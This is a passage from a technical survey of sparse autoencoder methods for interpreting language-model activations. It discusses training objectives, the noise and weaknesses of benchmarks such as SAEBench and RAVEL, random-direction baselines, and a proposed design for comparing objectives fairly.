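Consistency may also be the wrong goal for some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs are often active at scattered positions and don't vary smoothly. It trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole span of text, which doesn't require neighbouring tokens to have similar codes. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the contrastive loss to neighbouring video frames, where it competes with reconstruction for the SAE's limited capacity.

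The closest successor to the vision theorems, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), uses pairs of texts instead of neighbouring tokens. It trains on the difference between the activations of two texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts, and encodes that difference as a sparse set of concept shifts. It therefore assumes that few concepts change, which Menon's loss did not. The method aims to find steering vectors, but its training signal still comes from the activations, so a concept that changes between two texts can get a latent even if the model's later layers don't use it.

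## How to check whether a new training objective worked

Researchers who propose a new objective usually compare its SAEs with standard ones on several benchmarks. Only some of these benchmarks measure what the language model does after an intervention, and an SAE can score well on any of the benchmarks even if its latents aren't individually meaningful.

### What the common measures test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected the most widely used measures into one benchmark. The simplest is loss recovered, which compares the model's cross-entropy in three conditions:

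$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H_{\text{SAE}}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal cross-entropy, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the cross-entropy when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the cross-entropy when zeros replace it. Zeros usually ruin the predictions, so an SAE can score close to 1 even if it makes the predictions much worse. For example, if the three values are 3, 3.5 and 13, the score is 0.95, but the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls to about 61 per cent of its original value, on a geometric average.

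Sparse probing tests whether latents track a concept, without intervening on the model. It finds the few latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then measures how well a probe can detect the concept from those latents alone.

Two other measures do ablate latents, but they measure the effect on a probe, not on the language model. Spurious correlation removal uses a probe trained on biased data, as in the experiment on professors and nurses by Marks and colleagues. The score depends on how much of the bias disappears after the experimenter zeroes a few latents associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation trains one probe per class, such as each profession, and zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is high if this damages that class's probe but not the others.

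Karvonen and colleagues note that both measures take little compute because they need only the SAE and stored activations. For the same reason, a latent for $x_1$ in the two-variable example could score well on them. Zeroing it would change the output of a probe that reads $x_1$, even though the model's output doesn't depend on $x_1$.

| Measure | Intervention | What it records | Tests the model's output? |
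|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the whole activation | Next-token loss | Yes, for all latents together |
| Sparse probing | None | A probe's accuracy | No |
| Spurious correlation removal | Zero a few latents | A biased probe's accuracy | No |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Zero a few latents | Several probes' accuracy | No |
| RAVEL | Swap the values of selected latents | The model's answers | Yes |

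### One RAVEL item

In a typical RAVEL item, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The test works like this:

1. Encode the model's activations at the words "Paris" and "Tokyo".
2. Train a mask that selects which latents at "Paris" take their value from "Tokyo".
3. Decode the edited latents and put the result back into the residual stream at "Paris".
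4. Let the model complete "Paris is in the country of". The answer "Japan" counts towards the cause score.
5. Make the same edit in "People in Paris speak the language". The answer "French" counts towards the isolation score.

In an ideal SAE, the edit might look like this:

| Latent | Value at "Paris" | Value at "Tokyo" | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in France | 4 | 0 | 0 |
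| Located in Japan | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| French-speaking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Japanese-speaking | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Large city | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the SAE instead had one latent for everything French and another for everything Japanese, swapping them would change the language as well as the country, so the edit would pass the cause test but fail the isolation test.

RAVEL's overall score is the average of its cause and isolation scores, so a useless edit can score about 0.5. For example, an edit that changes nothing has perfect isolation but no cause, while one that turns Paris completely into Tokyo has perfect cause but no isolation. A RAVEL score should therefore be compared with 0.5 rather than zero.

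### How noisy the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. Chanin used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to exceed this noise with 95 per cent confidence.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
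|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The overall RAVEL score varies much less than its cause component, so the isolation score must tend to fall when the cause score rises. The mask can apparently raise one while lowering the other, which is a reason to report both.

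These thresholds leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger. The 2026 paper *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that, in one configuration, the overall RAVEL score had a standard deviation of 0.009 across five training seeds. With that standard deviation, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 0.035 for a difference between two single training runs. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds, a different SAE had the highest RAVEL cause score for each seed.

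Chanin recommends against using either spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE built from those features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The RAVEL score is therefore the most informative of the lower scores that Karvonen found for SAEs trained end to end.

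### SAEs with random directions

A good RAVEL score would be strong evidence for an SAE's latents if an SAE with random latents could not get one. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), tested this with three kinds of restricted SAE:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A softly frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
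- A frozen encoder keeps its random reading vectors, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Among BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, fully trained ones scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL at L0 values of 160 and above. Those with frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, and those with softly frozen decoders scored up to 0.78.

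The highest scores come from single training runs. Over three runs at an L0 of 160, the softly frozen SAEs averaged 0.728 (standard deviation 0.038) and the fully trained ones averaged 0.720 (standard deviation 0.049). These averages are about equal, so there is no good evidence that soft freezing is better.

Other measures also differed less between the SAEs than one might expect. At the same L0, probes using one latent had an accuracy of 0.721 with the fully trained SAE and 0.692 with the SAE whose decoder was frozen. Automatically written labels predicted activations with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the softly frozen one.

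### How an edit can succeed without meaningful latents

RAVEL edits many latents at once, and training the mask selects a combination that works. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation determines the country and the second determines the language. The edit should add $(1.2, 0)$, and two latents active on "Tokyo" contribute $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Adding either contribution alone would disturb the language, but their sum is $(1.2, 0)$. The edit therefore changes the country without affecting the language, even though neither latent represents the country.

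In a real SAE with 160 latents active on each city name, the mask can choose many combinations from up to 320 latents, so even random directions may add up to a useful edit. A frozen-decoder SAE also has a trained encoder, so its latents can still respond to particular properties of the text.

Softly frozen directions are much less random than the name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a softly frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but it can still learn a large component along that feature.

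Their results with stricter limits suggest that this component matters. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160. Its second column follows from the geometry.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest cosine with a chosen perpendicular direction | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
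| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

The frozen decoder scored only 0.062 above 0.5, compared with 0.220 above for the fully trained SAE. Learning the directions therefore helped considerably, but a modest learned component was enough to get most of the benefit.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama-3-8B, where all the SAEs, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. Useless edits would score about the same, so these tests provide little evidence about either kind of SAE, and the similar scores don't strongly support the random baselines.

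The study shows that a good benchmark score doesn't imply meaningful latents. It doesn't show that trained latents are meaningless or have no effect, because RAVEL never tests them one at a time. It also doesn't show that training makes no difference, since fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher on RAVEL than restricted ones in 20 of 30 comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

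### Dictionaries built from known concepts

An earlier standard of comparison was a dictionary that is good by design. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

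Each value of an attribute gets one vector, equal to the average activation on prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[x\mid \text{recipient}=\text{Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[x].$$

To change the recipient from Mary to Alice, the experimenter subtracts Mary's vector and adds Alice's. Patching in the activation from a prompt that really mentions Alice gives the correct prediction for comparison. The supervised edits generally produced the same prediction as patching on more than 80 per cent of prompts.

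For an SAE, Makelov and colleagues searched for a few latents to remove and a few to add that would bring the activation closest to the one from the target prompt. They didn't require the latents to match the three attributes, since an SAE might divide the task differently and still be useful. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing the whole activation, without separating the attributes.

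In 2024, Makelov and colleagues found that standard SAEs gave much weaker control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general text often needed edits to 32 or more latents, and some of these edits overwrote nearly the whole reconstruction. SAEs trained only on prompts from the task did better. When the researchers froze the decoders of these task-trained SAEs at random directions, the SAEs performed much worse, about as badly as those trained on general text.

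In the published version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found that some newer designs, especially TopK SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary when an edit changed only two latents. But these SAEs were also trained on the task's own prompts, and the TopK version had three active latents per activation, matching the three attributes. SAEs can therefore learn well-separated latents under favourable conditions, but those trained on ordinary text may not.

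The limit of two latents may explain why random directions failed here but did fairly well on RAVEL. A large set of random directions can be combined to produce almost any edit, but two would produce the needed edit only by chance. A benchmark for causally relevant latents should therefore limit how many latents an edit may use, and report results at several limits.

### Whether interpretability scores predict steering

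Interpretability scores take less work than steering tests, but they predicted steering performance only weakly across the 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained. The correlation measure, Kendall's $\tau_b$, is roughly the share of SAE pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table shows $\tau_b$ by sparsity, before and after choosing latents by their effect on token confidence.

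| SAEs compared | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.298 | 0.082 |
| L0 about 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| L0 about 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| L0 about 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| L0 about 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| L0 about 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| L0 about 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The correlation across all 90 SAEs has a 95 per cent interval of 0.16 to 0.42 before selection and −0.06 to 0.22 after it. Within groups of equal sparsity, the correlation before selection averaged only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so some of the overall correlation seems to come from differences in sparsity. This matters for testing a new objective because the SAEs being compared should have the same L0. Each group contains only 15 SAEs, so the correlations for individual groups are imprecise.

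The correlation also depended on the SAE's design. It was −0.20 for Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other four designs.

In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering score from selecting latents. The percentage improvement is hard to interpret because an SAE that starts with a very low score can improve by a large percentage and still steer badly. The published version uses the final steering score instead.

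In both versions, Wang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 100 concepts from each SAE's own latents, so an SAE could get a better steering score because its concepts were easier. This adds noise that could hide a stronger relationship. Using the same concepts for every SAE would remove the problem, but some SAEs might have no latent for some of them.

### Distinct latents and independent control

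Even if every latent steers its own concept, steering one may also change other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), using sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence had a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers could correlate two of these properties in the training text, for example by making most sentences about science positive.

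They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The latents looked well separated when judged by what activated them. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten or more latents.

For the steering test, they chose the latent with the highest attribution for each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its largest activation. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how every concept changed. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in the log-probability of value $j$ after steering with the latent for value $i$, the two scores are

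$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ji}|}.$$

The sums cover only values of other concepts, because values of the same concept affect each other. For example, making a sentence more positive must make it less negative. A latent has low selectivity if it changes many other concepts, and low independence if many other latents change its concept.

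With almost uncorrelated training text, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33, and average independence between 0.21 and 0.31. At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Since the sum covers seven to nine values, a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended one. Some latents scored above 1. Raising the correlation in the training text to 0.9 usually made little difference, so correlated training data was not the main cause of the low averages.

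Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every case and usually 1.00. They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces of the activations, a property they call disjointness, but cannot be controlled independently.

Both findings can hold if, for example, the "positive" latent raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while the "past tense" latent raises positive sentiment by 0.5 and past tense by 3.

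| Latents steered | Change in positive sentiment | Change in past tense |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 2 | 1 |
| "Past tense" | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both | 2.5 | 4 |

The effects add up exactly, so you can predict the combined effect from the separate ones. But using the "positive" latent to change the sentiment also changes the tense.

Additive effects are weaker evidence of separate subspaces than Mueller and colleagues suggest. If the later layers responded linearly, the effects of any two latents would add up, even if both had the same decoder direction. Their additivity test may therefore mostly measure how linear the model's response is. Objectives like that of Menon and colleagues reward linear responses, so SAEs trained with them could do better on such a test without having more selective latents.

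The experiment used only four concepts, very strong steering, and probes instead of generated text, so the side effects may differ in size in ordinary use. But they did not show up in the activation statistics, so a test of a new objective also has to measure unrelated outputs.

### A design for comparing objectives

A fair comparison would train each objective on the same layer of the same model, using the same text and the same number of latents. It would cover several L0 values, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend values from 20 to 200. The rest of the design could look like this:

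1. **Match the compute.** If the new objective costs twice as much per token, train one set of standard SAEs on the same text and another on twice as much. The same text and the same compute can't both hold in a single comparison.
2. **Train at least five SAEs per objective,** each from a different seed.
3. **Add restricted SAEs.** Train frozen-decoder, softly frozen and frozen-encoder versions under every objective, and include a completely random SAE.
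4. **Sample latents at random** from those active often enough to test. Use the same number from each SAE, with similar activation frequencies, and don't drop latents that steer badly. Report how many latents were too rarely active to include.
5. **Predict each latent's effect in advance,** using one set of texts, and test the prediction on others. Use the same test tokens for every SAE.
6. **Measure three things for each latent:** the change in the predicted output, the change in unrelated outputs, and the consistency of the effect across contexts.

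The single-latent tests should follow the protocol described earlier, with matched controls and both ways of handling the SAE error term. For steering, the total change in the output should be kept the same across methods.

Statistical comparisons of objectives should count each training run as one sample, however many latents it produces. Latents from one SAE share the same seed, so comparing even a thousand of them can't show whether another run would give the same result. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.009, as in the RAVEL example above, five runs per objective can reliably detect a difference in average scores of about 0.013. If the standard deviation is 0.049, as for the fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, the difference has to be about 0.07 for five runs to detect it.

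The published comparisons each lack several of these elements.

| Element | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Equal L0 and compute | Braun and colleagues' main comparison matched neither, although separate tests did match L0 or give the standard SAE more text. |
| Several training runs | Braun and colleagues compared decoder directions across seeds, but their main comparison used one SAE of each type. |
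| Frozen baselines | Menon, Braun, Olmo, Karvonen and their colleagues did not include any. |
| Unfiltered latents in equal numbers | Menon and colleagues chose latents by hand, and clamped more of them at once in the new SAEs than in the standard ones. |
| An independent prediction | Olmo and colleagues took the target tokens from each latent's own decoder direction. |
| Off-target effects | Lee and Heimersheim measured the total change in the output without separating intended from unintended effects. |
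| Consistency | Hoang and colleagues tested it on ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but not on SAEs trained with the newer objectives. |

Kaneko and colleagues compared Sparse-to-Sparse learning with other methods. Their comparison is closer to an adequate test than most because they matched the total change in the output and included ablation controls. But they tested latents mainly in groups and did not check whether a randomly chosen latent has the effect its label predicts.
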